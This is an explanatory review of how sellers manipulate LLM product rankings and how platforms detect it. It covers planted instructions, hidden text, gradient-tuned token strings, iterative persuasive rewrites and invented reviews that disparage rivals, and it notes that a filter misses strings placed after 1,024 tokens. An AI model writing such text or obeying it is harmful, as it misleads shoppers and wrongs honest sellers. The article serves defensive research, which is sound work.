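# Defenses against ranking manipulation in LLM product search and how well they work

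## How can a seller's text move a product up, and where can a platform intervene?

In LLM product search, a large language model (LLM), a program that reads and generates text, compares several products and recommends some of them in order. It appears in chatbots that browse the web, in the written answers that Google and Bing add to their ordinary results, and in the search tools of online shops. The model relies largely on the names, descriptions, specifications and reviews in product listings. Sellers write much of this text, and a high position brings them customers, so they have a reason to write for the model as well as the buyer.

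Researchers use the term generative engine optimization (GEO) for editing one's own content so that LLM-based search shows or cites it more prominently. Much of it is harmless. For example, a seller who replaces a vague description with a clear one also helps the shopper. GEO becomes manipulation when the text moves the product up for reasons unrelated to how well it suits the query. The boundary is unclear, but a platform has to draw one if it wants to stop manipulation without punishing good copywriting.

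### From query to ranked list

When a shopper types a query, a conventional search engine or a lookup in the shop's own catalogue picks a short list of candidates, about ten in most of the research. Software then combines the candidates' texts, the query and the operator's standing instructions into one prompt for a model, called an LLM ranker, which lists the products in order of preference. Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024) used such a prompt in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*. It began with an instruction to return a numbered list, then gave one line of data (name, description, price, capacity, customer rating and so on) for each of ten fictitious coffee machines, and ended with a request for an affordable machine.

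In *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025), retrieval for a query q returns a set of products P = {p1, …, pn}, each with a brand, a price and a short description. The ranker orders them as R(q, P) = [p(1), …, p(n)], with p(1) in first place. The attacker picks one target product and adds text to its description, but does not change the query, the other listings or the ranker.

Some services answer in prose instead of a numbered list, so in *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024) ranked products by the order in which an answer mentions them. They averaged each product's position over repeated runs because the same model can answer the same question differently.

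### Why the seller's words count

An LLM ranker processes the full text of every candidate, so tone and argument can affect the order along with the facts. Keyword matching and click counts don't measure how well a text argues. The LLM's prompt also combines the operator's instructions and the sellers' text in one continuous text, with nothing that reliably separates them, so a command inside a product description can work like a command from the operator.

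A seller's text can also move a product up without giving the model commands. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025) point out in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* that a shopper who asks for a camera recommendation has already given the model the task of choosing one. The attacker only has to persuade the model that a particular camera is the best, and the model can recommend it while still following the shopper's request exactly.

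Models differ in how much weight they give to a product's text. Pfrommer and colleagues collected manufacturers' web pages for eight products in each of 50 categories, then had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite the pages so that any product's name could appear with any rival's description. This let them separate the effect of a familiar name from the effect of the text. GPT-4 Turbo's rankings depended heavily on names and little on the pages. With Llama 3 70B, names mattered most in some categories and page text in others. All the models favoured products that came early in the prompt, so a listing far down the retrieved list starts at a disadvantage, whatever it contains.

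### Four kinds of manipulation

In *SCI-Defense*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) searched ten Amazon listings for a PCV valve hose, a rubber hose in a car engine's emission control system. The hose they had chosen as the target ranked tenth. Its seller could try to raise that rank in several ways.

The most direct method is to write an instruction to the model, such as a sentence telling the shopping assistant to name the seller's hose first. The seller can leave the sentence in plain view or hide it from shoppers, for example in tiny white letters on a white page, where software that extracts the page's text may still pick it up. Nestaas and colleagues tested simple instructions on two commercial search tools, Bing Copilot and Perplexity. They put up web pages for fictitious cameras and asked for a recommendation among these and real cameras from makers such as Nikon and Fujifilm. Bing Copilot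 recommended the fictitious camera in 34.0% of trials without an attack and in 59.4% with one, slightly above the 57.9% for the real cameras. The queries named the researchers' website because the pages would not have surfaced otherwise, so the figures apply only to pages that are already among the candidates. The figures also predate protections that Microsoft added after the researchers reported the problem in March 2024.

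Pfrommer and colleagues automated the search for an effective instruction. An attacking LLM proposed several texts, a program inserted each into the target product's page and recorded the product's resulting rank, and the attacking LLM then tried to improve the most successful texts. The target in each category was the product that ranked lowest on average. On average, the attack closed 58% of the gap to first place with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 83% with GPT-4 Turbo and 96% with Llama 3 70B, so GPT-4 Turbo was more vulnerable than GPT-3.5 Turbo despite being more capable. Texts tuned against GPT-4 Turbo also closed 54% of the gap when a Perplexity model read them from live web pages.

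Kumar and Lakkaraju had shown a few months earlier that the text need not mean anything. Their method adds a string of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) chosen by automated search for its effect on rank. In the hose's listing, it would look like a jumble of half-words and punctuation at the end of the description. The search starts from a row of placeholder characters. At each step, it measures how likely the model is to begin its answer with the target in first place. It then uses the model's gradients, which indicate how changing each token would alter that likelihood, to find promising replacements, and swaps a token. One target was a $199 coffee machine that the open model Llama-2 almost never recommended to a shopper looking for an affordable one. After 100 steps, the model ranked it first. But when the researchers shuffled the ten products, a string tuned on one fixed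 order improved the machine's rank in only about 40% of 200 trials. Shuffling the products during the search as well produced a much more robust string.

The hose rose to first place through a persuasive insertion, which is fluent text that gives reasons to choose the product. An LLM wrote a review in the voice of an invented buyer, and the researchers' program appended it to the seller's description. The buyer explains what a good hose has to withstand, claims to have tried several, and criticizes competitors by name, saying that one was awkward to fit in tight spaces, another kinked and restricted the airflow, and a third failed in the heat. The review then gives advice on finding a good price and firmly recommends the hose. None of its claims are based on testing. The text contains no commands to the model or strange characters, and it damages the rivals' standing while raising the target's.

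Inflation is a milder tactic, in which the seller claims the product suits every need or states ordinary claims with unusual certainty. Yu and colleagues generated texts for car parts that were aimed at both hobbyists and professional mechanics, with claims that the parts could be used in cars, trucks, motorcycles and motorhomes. Across six Amazon categories, texts of this type improved the target's rank in 17.5% of 120 searches, while texts stuffed with search terms did so in 36.7%. A rewrite in a more authoritative tone, which mostly adds adverbs of certainty, improved the rank in 13.3% of 480 searches, but the share of targets in the top three was nearly unchanged, at 7.7% compared with 7.1% for the original listings. These gains are small, but they take the seller almost no effort, and the text is hard to distinguish from enthusiastic copywriting.

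### What access each attack needs

To compute gradients, an attacker needs the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour. Open models have published weights, but most commercial developers don't release theirs. An attacker without the weights can still tune a string on an open model and hope that it works on a closed one. With trial-and-error methods such as Pfrommer and colleagues' search, the attacker only needs to submit candidate texts and observe the resulting order. Adding a plain instruction, writing a review in one attempt or rewriting text to sound more confident requires no access to the ranker.

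More access to the ranking model does not necessarily produce a stronger attack. *GEO-BENCH* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 methods on 729 targets, with the open model Llama-3.1-8B as the main ranker. Most of the targets were products, but one of the five datasets, which counted for a fifth of the averages, mixed products with news, debate and web pages. The paper reports each result as a normalized rank gain, which is the number of places a target climbs divided by the most it could climb in that list, so a move from last to first counts as 1. The attackers who used the model's weights did not know the exact prompt the ranker would later use, as is normal for an outsider.

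| Attack | Access to the ranker | Normalized rank gain | Targets moved to first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Lakkaraju's string method (30 targets only) | weights | 0.013 | 0% |
| Optimized string with a readability term | weights | 0.026 | 6% |
| Optimized string with a fluency term | weights | 0.031 | 10% |
| Persuasive text written in one attempt | none | 0.053 | 7% |
| Six strongest rewriting styles | none | 0.079 to 0.125 | 9% to 22% |
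| Trial-and-error search | queries | 0.179 | 24% |

The strings did worst, even though the researchers had tuned them on the ranking model's own weights. A string tuned to one prompt seems to lose most of its effect under another, whereas a sales argument still works. An attacker who also knew the platform's prompt might benefit more from access to the weights, but Nimase and colleagues did not test that case. Trial-and-error search beat the best rewriting style in the table, but the difference was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Keeping the model and prompt secret does little against sellers who write persuasive prose, and it does not prevent sellers from submitting queries and learning from the answers.

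### How far a determined attacker gets

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, built an attack called CORE around that kind of learning. CORE gives an LLM the query, the candidates and the attacker's desired order, and prompts it for a rationale that would lead to that order. The program appends this draft to the target's listing, submits the list to the ranker and compares the resulting order with the desired one. If the two differ too much, an LLM revises the draft and the loop runs again. The text is either a chain of reasoning that arrives at the target or a customer review. The review in the hose's listing came out of this loop after three rounds. Jin and colleagues also made optimized strings, using the weights of a smaller open model that they had prompted to imitate the real ranker.

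CORE was tested on Amazon products in 15 categories, with 200 products in each. The candidates were the top ten search results for each product, and the rankers were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok 3, all commercial models from 2024 and 2025. The target was always the last of the retrieved items, and with its original text it never reached the top five. With the best strategy, CORE moved it to first place in 80.3% of cases on average, into the top three in 86.6% and into the top five in 91.4%. Strings were far less effective. In the automotive category, they moved the target into GPT-4o's top three in 48% of cases, compared with 90% for invented reviews.

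These rates apply to an attacker who knows the query and the rival listings and writes with the same model that does the ranking. They also depend on the model. Yu and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Jin's, ran the published attack code with the smaller GPT-4o mini in every role. Over 480 attacks on Amazon searches, split equally between reasoning and review texts, the target reached the top three in 50.6% of cases, about seven times the rate for unaltered Amazon targets. The two groups of experiments used the same code, but their results differ by more than 30 percentage points. Neither took place on a live shopping service, where the candidates and the shopper's wording change from one search to the next.

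An effective attack also gives other sellers a reason to attack. Nestaas and colleagues tested four competing listings on Bing and Perplexity, varying how many carried an attack. A seller gained by attacking, whatever the others did. But when the attacks competed, the search tools recommended every product less often than if none of the sellers had attacked. Sellers cannot easily escape this situation on their own, but the platform can change how much a seller gains from an attack.

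### Where a platform can step in

A platform can first intervene before any search, when it sets rules for what sellers may list. It can forbid fabricated reviews like the one in the hose's listing and penalize sellers who post them. Search engines have long had similar guidelines for web pages, which recommend descriptive page addresses and prohibit stuffing a page with keywords. A shop that hosts its listings has more power to enforce its rules than a chatbot that reads the open web, because the shop controls what appears on its pages and can close a seller's account.

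After retrieval, the platform can clean or rewrite the candidates' text before the ranker reads it. Software might cut every description to a fixed length, which would probably remove the hose's review because it comes after the original description. A second LLM might instead restate each listing in neutral language, keeping the measurements and dropping the story. The platform does not need to know which seller cheated, but the drawback is that honest listings get the same treatment.

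Flagging, by contrast, marks suspicious listings and leaves the rest as they are. The signals include improbable character sequences, telltale phrases, and the verdict of a second LLM acting as a judge. Some of these checks can run as soon as a seller uploads a text, but others have to wait until a query brings up the competing listings. For example, the judge that Yu and colleagues used for the hose received the names of the other nine candidates so that it could recognize attacks on them. A claim that a product fits every vehicle is also easier to assess alongside rival listings.

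The platform can also intervene at the ranker, by training it further, instructing it to disregard sales talk, or changing how the ranking is collected. Nimase and colleagues, for instance, had each model rank the same candidates in ten shuffled orders and took the target's median position. This reduces the advantage of appearing early in the prompt, but it doesn't protect against a review that is equally persuasive in every position.

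The platform's last chance to intervene is after the ranker has ordered the products. In Yu and colleagues' system, the ranker orders all the candidates, and the program then moves any flagged listing to the bottom while keeping the others in the same relative order. This returned the hose to tenth place. Because demotion relies entirely on the earlier flag, a manipulated listing that the check misses keeps its improved position, and an honest listing that is wrongly flagged drops to the bottom.

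## How is a defense tested, and what do its scores mean?

A detector can miss a manipulated listing or flag an honest one, so researchers report two rates. Recall is the share of manipulated listings that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of honest listings that it flags. If a detector flags 90 of 100 manipulated listings and 20 of 1,000 honest ones, its recall is 90% and its false-positive rate is 2%.

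Neither rate means much without the other, since a detector that flags everything has a recall of 100%. Most detectors give each listing a score, and the platform flags listings that score above a threshold it chooses. Lowering the threshold catches more manipulation but also flags more honest sellers.

Researchers overstate how well a detector works if they choose its threshold on the same listings they use for the final results. Yu and colleagues therefore set aside a fifth of their queries as validation data. They chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks there while flagging at most 1% of honest texts. On the test queries, the same thresholds flagged 1.2% of honest texts. The researchers made one design change after seeing test results, dropping a component that measured how similar the candidates were to one another. They disclosed this change, and it probably did little to inflate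 the results because the validation data also clearly favoured it.

Nimase and colleagues set their thresholds on the same original descriptions they used to count false positives, so they chose their 6% false-positive rate rather than discovering it. They also set a threshold for 5% false positives on four datasets and tested it on the fifth, where it flagged 10.4% of the original descriptions on average. In one dataset of 30 products, it flagged 43%.

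### Why a high AUROC can hide missed attacks

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) compares detectors without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a detector scores a random manipulated text above a random honest one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(manipulated score > honest score) + ½ P(equal scores)

A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means that every manipulated text scores above every honest one.

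Suppose 95 of 100 honest listings score 0.1, while the other five, which are written in very enthusiastic language, score 0.7. All 100 manipulated listings score 0.5. Each manipulated listing outscores 95 of the 100 honest ones, so the AUROC is 0.95. But a platform that accepts at most 1% false positives has to set its threshold above 0.7, where it catches none of the manipulated listings. If it accepted 5%, it could lower the threshold to just under 0.5 and catch all of them.

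Real detectors have a milder version of this gap. Yu and colleagues tested several rewriting styles, one of which adds invented sources to a product description. Their detector separated these rewrites from honest texts with an AUROC of 0.952, but flagged only 12.7% of them at its strict threshold. Nimase and colleagues found the same pattern for Content Improvement, a rewrite that combines several styles. Their LLM judge had an AUROC of 0.91, but flagged 31% of the rewrites when allowed to flag 6% of the originals. AUROC averages the detection rate over all false-positive rates, including those at which a detector would flag a third of a shop's honest sellers.

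### Counting the attacks that worked

Recall counts all attacks equally, including those that gained the seller nothing. Yu and colleagues therefore also report top-three success with and without the defense. This is the share of all attacks whose target product ends up in the top three.

In the tests, 16.5% of the targets ranked in the top three with their original text, and among web passages the share was 63.5%. A defense that only undid the manipulation would bring top-three success back to about 16.5%. A lower rate means the defense leaves some sellers worse off than their honest text would have, which a platform may well want as a penalty.

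The blocking rate leaves out the targets that started in the top three:

blocking rate = flagged attacks that had moved their target into the top three ÷ all attacks that had moved their target into the top three

The main experiment's blocking rate is based on the 467 of its 1,152 attacks that had lifted a target into the top three from a lower rank. Several smaller experiments produced only four to fourteen such attacks, so blocking one more would have changed the rate by 7 to 25 percentage points.

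Yu and colleagues measure a defense's effect on honest sellers by how many of their listings it alters or demotes, how many it pushes out of the top three, and how far their listings move on average.

### Measuring the climb

Top-three success ignores a climb from tenth place to fourth. Normalized rank gain counts every place. In a list of L products,

normalized rank gain = (rank before − rank after) ÷ (L − 1)

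A target that climbs from eighth to third in a list of ten scores (8 − 3)/9 = 0.56, and one that falls from third to eighth scores −0.56. In a list of eight, the same five-place climb scores 5/7, or 0.71. If the model leaves the target out of its answer, Nimase and colleagues give it a rank of L + 1 and limit the score to between −1 and 1.

This measure would average only about 0.5 even if every edit moved its target to first place, because every product in a list takes a turn as the target, including those already near the top. The trial-and-error search's average of 0.179 is therefore somewhat more than a third of the possible gain, or about 1.6 places in a list of ten.

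Residual gain is what remains of that average after a filter. Nimase and colleagues replace each flagged edit with the original text, so it contributes a gain of zero:

residual gain = sum of the gains from unflagged edits ÷ number of all edits

For Content Improvement, the average gain was 0.125 and the judge flagged 31% of the edits. If the judge had flagged edits at random, the residual gain would have been about 0.086. It was 0.108, because most of the edits it flagged had not promoted their target. The residual gain can drop slightly below zero if a filter removes the edits that helped and leaves those that backfired.

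Residual gain also assumes a lenient platform, where a seller whose edit the filter catches gets the original text back and loses nothing. Yu and colleagues' system instead moves that seller's listing to the bottom of the ranking, so the same detector can score differently on residual gain and defended top-three success.

### Three test beds

Much of the evidence on defenses comes from three collections of queries, texts and attacks. Yu and colleagues built one to test their own defense, SCI-Defense, and Nimase and colleagues built GEO-Bench to compare attacks. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) introduced GEO-DefenseBench, which contains web documents instead of product listings.

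| | Yu and colleagues | Nimase and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 480 Amazon queries and 96 web queries, with ten texts each in almost all cases | 83 lists of 7 to 10 items, mostly products | 88 web queries with ten documents each |
| Manipulation | 1,152 CORE attacks | 15 methods applied to 729 targets | 616 documents from seven rewriting methods |
| Target | last item retrieved | every item in turn | one document per query |
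| Models that rank or answer | GPT-4o mini | four LLMs and one cross-encoder | five LLMs, after a reranker picks five documents |
| Main outcome | place in the top three | normalized rank gain | citation in the answer |

Yu and colleagues took their web queries from MS MARCO, a public collection of search questions and web passages. They ran the CORE attack twice for each of the 576 test queries, once to produce a chain of reasoning and once a review. The 5,754 honest texts are the original versions of all the candidates, including the targets. The researchers also applied the same fixed thresholds to other attacks, including nine rewriting styles, six kinds of short promotional text, and optimized strings that another team had published.

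Two features of this test bed may inflate a detector's scores. GPT-4o mini wrote the attacks, ranked the products and judged the texts, and a model may recognize text from its own family more easily than text from other models. CORE's texts are also long, so a detector can score well by responding to length alone. The ranker reads each list once, in retrieval order, and the target is always last, which puts the attacker at a disadvantage.

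Nimase and colleagues remove the effect of position by scoring the original and edited lists in the same ten shuffled orders. They use the same prompt for every method and rank with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B and GPT-4o mini. They also rank with a cross-encoder, which scores each query and text pair separately instead of comparing a whole list. To detect manipulation, they measure each text's perplexity (how poorly a language model predicts it), search the text for 78 promotional words and phrases, and ask an LLM judge whether it tries to influence a ranking system.

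The averages give each of the five datasets equal weight, although one dataset supplies 399 of the 729 targets. The optimized-string method with a readability term did well on that dataset and poorly on the others, so its average gain is 0.026 when each dataset counts equally and 0.097 when each target does.

Two unrelated benchmarks are called GEO-Bench. Aggarwal and colleagues, who introduced the term generative engine optimization, used the name in 2024 for a set of queries that measures how visible sources are in generated answers. Nimase and colleagues' benchmark came later. Li and colleagues drew 100 queries from "GEO-Bench" for their own test bed, almost certainly from the older set.

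For each of those 100 queries, Li and colleagues collected ten web documents through a search service and chose one to manipulate. They rewrote it with seven methods, without changing its facts. They used 12 of the queries to build their defense and the other 88 to test it, which gives 88 × 7 = 616 test instances. In each instance, a small model selects five of the ten documents, and an LLM then writes an answer with citations. The models that write the answers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, are much newer than the rankers in the product test beds.

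This test bed has its own measures. An attack succeeds if the answer cites the rewritten document at all. For semantic influence, GPT-5.5 rates on a scale from 0 to 4 how much the answer owes to that document, and the researchers rescale the average to run from 0 to 100. Benign-evidence retention shows whether a defense simply makes the model cite less:

benign-evidence retention = 100 × citations of unmanipulated documents ÷ citations in answers written from the original ten documents

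It can exceed 100% if the defended system cites more sources, which does not make the answers better.

The success rate counts every answer that cites the rewritten document, including those that would have cited the original anyway, so it doesn't measure how often the rewriting caused the citation. Without a defense, the five models cited the rewritten document in 50.3% of cases on average. The selection step, which picks five documents from ten, had admitted it in 345 of 616 instances (56%), whereas a random pick would admit it 50% of the time.

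The three groups also disagree about what a detector should catch. Yu and colleagues treat rewrites for fluency, simpler language, technical terms or unusual vocabulary as legitimate, so flagging one counts as a mistake. Nimase and colleagues call these styles "white-hat" but still expect their judge to distinguish them from original text, so missing one counts as a mistake. Li and colleagues count any rewrite by one of their seven methods as an attack, although they note elsewhere that honest optimization can use the same methods.

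### How the evaluation script changes the result

Nimase and colleagues measured how much an attack's apparent strength depends on the program that scores it. They ran the published code of StealthRank, a 2025 method that tunes a string for both rank and fluency. They then compared the scores that the resulting texts received from StealthRank's own evaluation script and from GEO-Bench's shared procedure, using Llama-3.1-8B as the ranker both times.

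| Dataset | Gain under StealthRank's script | Gain under GEO-Bench's procedure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| STSData | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| Ragroll | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| LLM Rank Optimizer | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| C-SEO Bench | 0.08 | −0.02 | 0.10 |
| RewriteToRank | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Mean | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

In a list of ten, this is the difference between climbing more than two places and climbing less than half a place. StealthRank's script wraps the prompt in the markers of an older Llama model, and it differs in how it lays out the products and words the shopper's request. GEO-Bench also takes the median over ten orderings. The researchers did not change these factors one at a time, so it is unknown which accounts for the drop.

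Optimized strings depend so much on the prompt that a new instruction to the ranker could stop them simply by changing the prompt, whatever the instruction says. A convincing test would include a control, such as an irrelevant instruction of the same length. If the strings barely work without the defense, blocking all of them prevents little manipulation.

Scores also depend on how much text an attacker may change. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanity's Last Choice* that existing benchmarks confuse how effective an attack method is with how much it is allowed to edit, because one method may add only a short sequence while another rewrites a whole page. GEO-Bench asks for fewer than 50 tokens when an LLM writes a persuasive text in one attempt, whereas CORE can append several paragraphs. This probably partly explains why CORE's published success rates are so much higher. Wen and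 colleagues propose that every evaluation state which part of a source the attacker may edit, which operations are allowed and what must stay intact.

### What the tests leave out

None of the three test beds uses live traffic. Yu and colleagues write that SCI-Defense runs in production at topcited.ai, but all their figures come from offline experiments. Language models wrote or rewrote nearly all of the manipulated text, and automated search produced the rest. It remains unknown how often real sellers manipulate their listings and in what mix of styles. Each experiment also changes only one candidate at a time, whereas several sellers may manipulate the same list.

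The candidate lists contain at most ten items, while a shop may have to choose those ten from millions. Wen and colleagues distinguish tests that give sources directly to a model from tests that pass them through retrieval, since an edit that raises a listing's rank might also change whether the listing reaches the ranker. The two product test beds skip retrieval. Li and colleagues include the step that narrows ten documents to five, but they put each rewritten document in its original's place among the ten, so their results don't show whether a search engine would still have found it.

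Nimase and colleagues warn that their detection rates may be optimistic because the attackers in their main experiments knew nothing about the detector. They also used short lists in English and had no human readers check whether an edit made a description more or less useful.

The product test beds also don't measure whether the promoted product suits the shopper. A manipulated listing in first place counts the same whether it displaces a better product or an equally good one. *SafeGEO* (2026), a test bed for shopping and other recommendation agents, does record suitability. Of its 1,800 targets, 97.4% violate at least one firm requirement in the user's request. In one case, the attacker's text tries to obscure that a product is too big for carry-on luggage, while the official product page gives the correct information. Such targets let a test measure how often manipulation leads the model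 to recommend something the user cannot use, which rank gain alone does not show.

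## Do filters for unnatural text, telltale words or unusual length catch manipulated listings?

The defenses that need the least computation examine only surface features of a listing's text. They measure how improbable its wording is, search it for telltale words or count its characters. None of these checks requires the shopper's query, so a platform can run them as soon as a seller uploads a text, using simple software or a small language model. Their success depends mostly on the kind of manipulation. Optimized strings look nothing like honest descriptions, so they are easier to catch than invented reviews, which can look exactly like honest ones.

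### How perplexity measures unnatural text

Researchers first proposed perplexity filters, which flag improbable text, to protect chatbots. Automated search can find strings that make a chatbot answer harmful requests it would normally refuse, and many of these strings look like gibberish. *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) and *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) suggested using the filters to detect such strings. Kumar and Lakkaraju's method for product listings uses the same kind of search, so these filters should also be able to detect its strings.

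A language model reads a text one token at a time. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity summarizes how probable the actual tokens were. For a text of N tokens x1, …, xN,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xi | x1, …, xi−1) )

where the sum runs over all N tokens and p(xi | x1, …, xi−1) is the probability that the model gave to token i after reading the tokens before it. A perplexity of 30 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 30 equally likely tokens.

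Suppose a hose's description contains the phrase "resists heat and oil", each word is one token, and the model gives the four words probabilities of 1/10, 1/5, 1/2 and 1/4. Their product is 1/400, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 400, or about 4.5. If a stray bracket with a probability of 1/40,000 replaces "oil", the product falls to 1/4,000,000 and the perplexity rises tenfold, to about 45.

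In a longer text, the same average hides the strange tokens. Take a description of 300 tokens with a perplexity of 30, and append a string of 20 tokens with a perplexity of 1,500. For the two together,

perplexity = exp( (300 × ln 30 + 20 × ln 1,500) / 320 ) ≈ 38

An honest description with a few part numbers could easily score 38. Jain and colleagues therefore also proposed a windowed filter, which splits the text into short pieces, calculates the perplexity of each and uses the highest value as the score for the whole text. With windows of ten tokens, the string in this example fills at least one window completely, so the surrounding description can't lower that window's score.

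Scoring perplexity in windows also gives honest listings higher scores. A row of part numbers or a list of compatible model years is hard to predict, and a ten-token window may contain no easier text to lower the average. A long listing has more windows, so it has more chances of a high score. The threshold for a windowed filter therefore has to be far above the perplexity of ordinary prose.

### Which manipulations raise perplexity

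Jin and colleagues measured the perplexity of their attack texts with GPT-2, a small open model from 2019. The original product texts averaged about 30, and optimized strings averaged about 1,500. Chains of reasoning that argued for the target product averaged between 68 and 75, depending on which model wrote them. Invented reviews scored between 31 and 33, almost the same as the originals.

Human readers also found the strings easiest to detect and the reviews hardest. Twenty annotators each read five samples of every type, rated their fluency from 1 to 5 and judged whether someone had manipulated them. They identified 98.5% of the strings as manipulated, 62.1% of the reasoning texts and 18.4% of the reviews. They also wrongly suspected 12% of the unaltered texts. The reviews averaged 4.6 for fluency, compared with 4.7 for the originals. A shop that relied on staff to notice unnatural wording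 would have the same difficulty with reviews as one that relied on perplexity.

Nimase and colleagues used the open model Vicuna-7B to calculate each description's perplexity before and after editing, then divided the edited score by the original. A ratio above 1 means the edit made the text less predictable. Kumar and Lakkaraju's strings had a ratio of 8.97, though only on the one dataset of 30 products where their method produced usable strings. Strings tuned for fluency or readability as well as rank had ratios of 4.32 and 1.56.

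Every fluent attack in the main comparison made the description more predictable. Persuasive text written in one attempt had a ratio of 0.69, and trial-and-error search had 0.75 or 0.77, depending on the attacking model. The six strongest rewriting styles ranged from 0.36 to 0.86. A terse, honest list of specifications is harder to predict than a language model's smooth prose about the same specifications, so a filter that removes high-perplexity listings would tend to favour the manipulated version over the original. A filter for unusually low perplexity would mostly catch text written with a language model, and honest sellers use language models too.

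The weaker ratios overlap with those of harmless edits. On RewriteToRank, a dataset of 200 products, strings with a readability term had an average ratio of 0.99, while rewrites that only introduced unusual vocabulary had 1.20. Those rewrites hardly improve a product's rank, yet a perplexity filter would be more likely to remove them than to remove the strings. On the one dataset that mixes products with news, debate and web pages, most fluent rewrites also had ratios slightly above 1.

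These ratios indicate which edits a filter might catch, but Nimase and colleagues did not run a perplexity filter with a threshold. A platform can calculate a ratio only for an edited listing, because a new one has no earlier version. Their descriptions are also short. RewriteToRank, for example, limited each one to 200 characters. A string would make up a smaller share of a full Amazon listing, so its ratio there would probably be closer to 1.

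Yu and colleagues tested a complete filter that used GPT-2 and windows of ten tokens. With a threshold set for 1% false positives on the validation queries, it flagged 2.8% of the reasoning attacks and 5.4% of the reviews in the test, along with 1.3% of the honest texts. The filter's recall on reasoning attacks was therefore only about twice its false-positive rate. Its AUROC was 0.664, somewhat better than chance. Part of this small advantage may come from length, since a long attack has more windows in which an improbable phrase can occur.

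### Why one perplexity test looks better than another

Jin and colleagues tested a perplexity filter, a pattern filter and a length limit against their own attacks. They concluded that all three reduced the attacks' success to some extent but that none was sufficient. Their result for the perplexity filter is more encouraging than the 2.8% and 5.4% that Yu and colleagues measured on attacks from the same published program, but the two groups scored different pieces of text in different ways.

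| | Jin and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Nimase and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text scored | attack text, apparently without the rest of the listing | first 1,024 tokens of the whole listing | whole description |
| Score | average perplexity | perplexity of the worst ten-token window | edited perplexity divided by original |
| Honest texts | about 30 | 1.3% above the threshold | 1 by definition |
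| Optimized strings | about 1,500 | none among the CORE attacks | 1.56 to 8.97 |
| Reasoning texts | 68 to 75 | 2.8% above the threshold | none tested |
| Invented reviews | 31 to 33 | 5.4% above the threshold | none tested |

The average perplexity of 1,500 for strings almost certainly describes the strings alone. Jin and colleagues' search began with 20 tokens, and as the calculation above shows, 20 tokens with that perplexity would raise the perplexity of a 300-token listing only from 30 to 38. A platform receives the listing in one piece and doesn't know where the seller's honest description ends, so unless it scores the text in windows, it can't obtain the high score that makes strings look easy to detect.

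Jin and colleagues report an average perplexity of 30 for the original listings and 68 to 75 for the reasoning texts. Judging by these averages, a limit of 50 would remove nearly all isolated strings and probably most of the reasoning texts, but it would let through most reviews. The averages don't show how many honest listings score above 50. If one in ten did, the limit would be useless for a large shop.

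Yu and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how many honest texts a windowed filter would flag. Suppose a threshold caught 75% of the attacks and flagged a share f of the honest texts. Any lower threshold would catch at least as many attacks, so the AUROC would be at least 0.75 × (1 − f). Since the measured AUROC was 0.664, the filter could catch three quarters of these attacks only by flagging at least 11% of honest texts, and probably many more. The choice of threshold explains much of the apparent conflict, because a low threshold removes a good deal of reasoning text along with honest listings, while one that spares honest sellers removes almost no reasoning text.

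Thresholds also transfer poorly between catalogues. Yu and colleagues set a threshold of 20,000 for the perplexity filter, one of three checks in SCI-Defense, without any optimized strings in their validation data. At that threshold, the filter caught only 22% of the strings that another team had tuned for fluency with StealthRank, and it flagged 0.23% of the honest descriptions from the same product collection. On that collection, a threshold of about 8,757 would have kept false positives to 1%. A platform would need to set the threshold on its own listings, ideally with some optimized strings included.

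Yu and colleagues' implementation also scored only the first 1,024 tokens of each listing, the most GPT-2 can process at once. Of their 1,152 attack texts, 457 reached this limit. Because CORE appends its text after the seller's description, the filter missed the end of the manipulation in some of these cases. A seller could avoid the check completely by placing a string after 1,024 tokens of ordinary prose. Yu and colleagues recommend scoring long texts in overlapping segments, which would close this gap with little overhead.

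Perplexity filters therefore mainly defend against optimized strings. These were the weakest attacks in Nimase and colleagues' comparison, but Jin and colleagues had much more success with strings tuned on an imitation of the real ranker. A carefully calibrated filter is inexpensive protection against such strings, but it does very little to stop a seller who asks a chatbot to write a convincing review.

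### Searching for telltale phrases

A pattern filter searches the listing for words or phrases that are common in manipulated text. It needs no language model, and the platform can tell a seller which phrase triggered it. Jin and colleagues published 20 of these patterns with their attack. Yu and colleagues flagged every listing that matched at least one pattern, which caught 88.9% of the reasoning attacks and 34.4% of the review attacks. The filter also flagged 19.6% of the honest texts.

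In a shop with 9,900 honest listings and 100 reasoning attacks, a filter with these rates would catch 89 of the attacks and flag about 1,940 honest listings. Only about one in 23 flagged listings would be manipulated. Staff could not realistically review so many false alarms, and automatic demotion would push down nearly a fifth of the honest listings.

Ordinary words cause the false alarms. Jin and colleagues' patterns include "first", "then" and "step", which appear in step-by-step arguments for a product but also in installation instructions. Yu and colleagues wrote their own rules and required at least two matches before flagging a text. These rules were better at recognizing the review attacks, catching 70.5% of them and 79.2% of the reasoning attacks. They also had 14.2% false positives, many caused by words such as "best" and "unlike". The researchers could not adjust the threshold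 finely enough to reach their target of 1% false positives, because the score is a whole number of matches.

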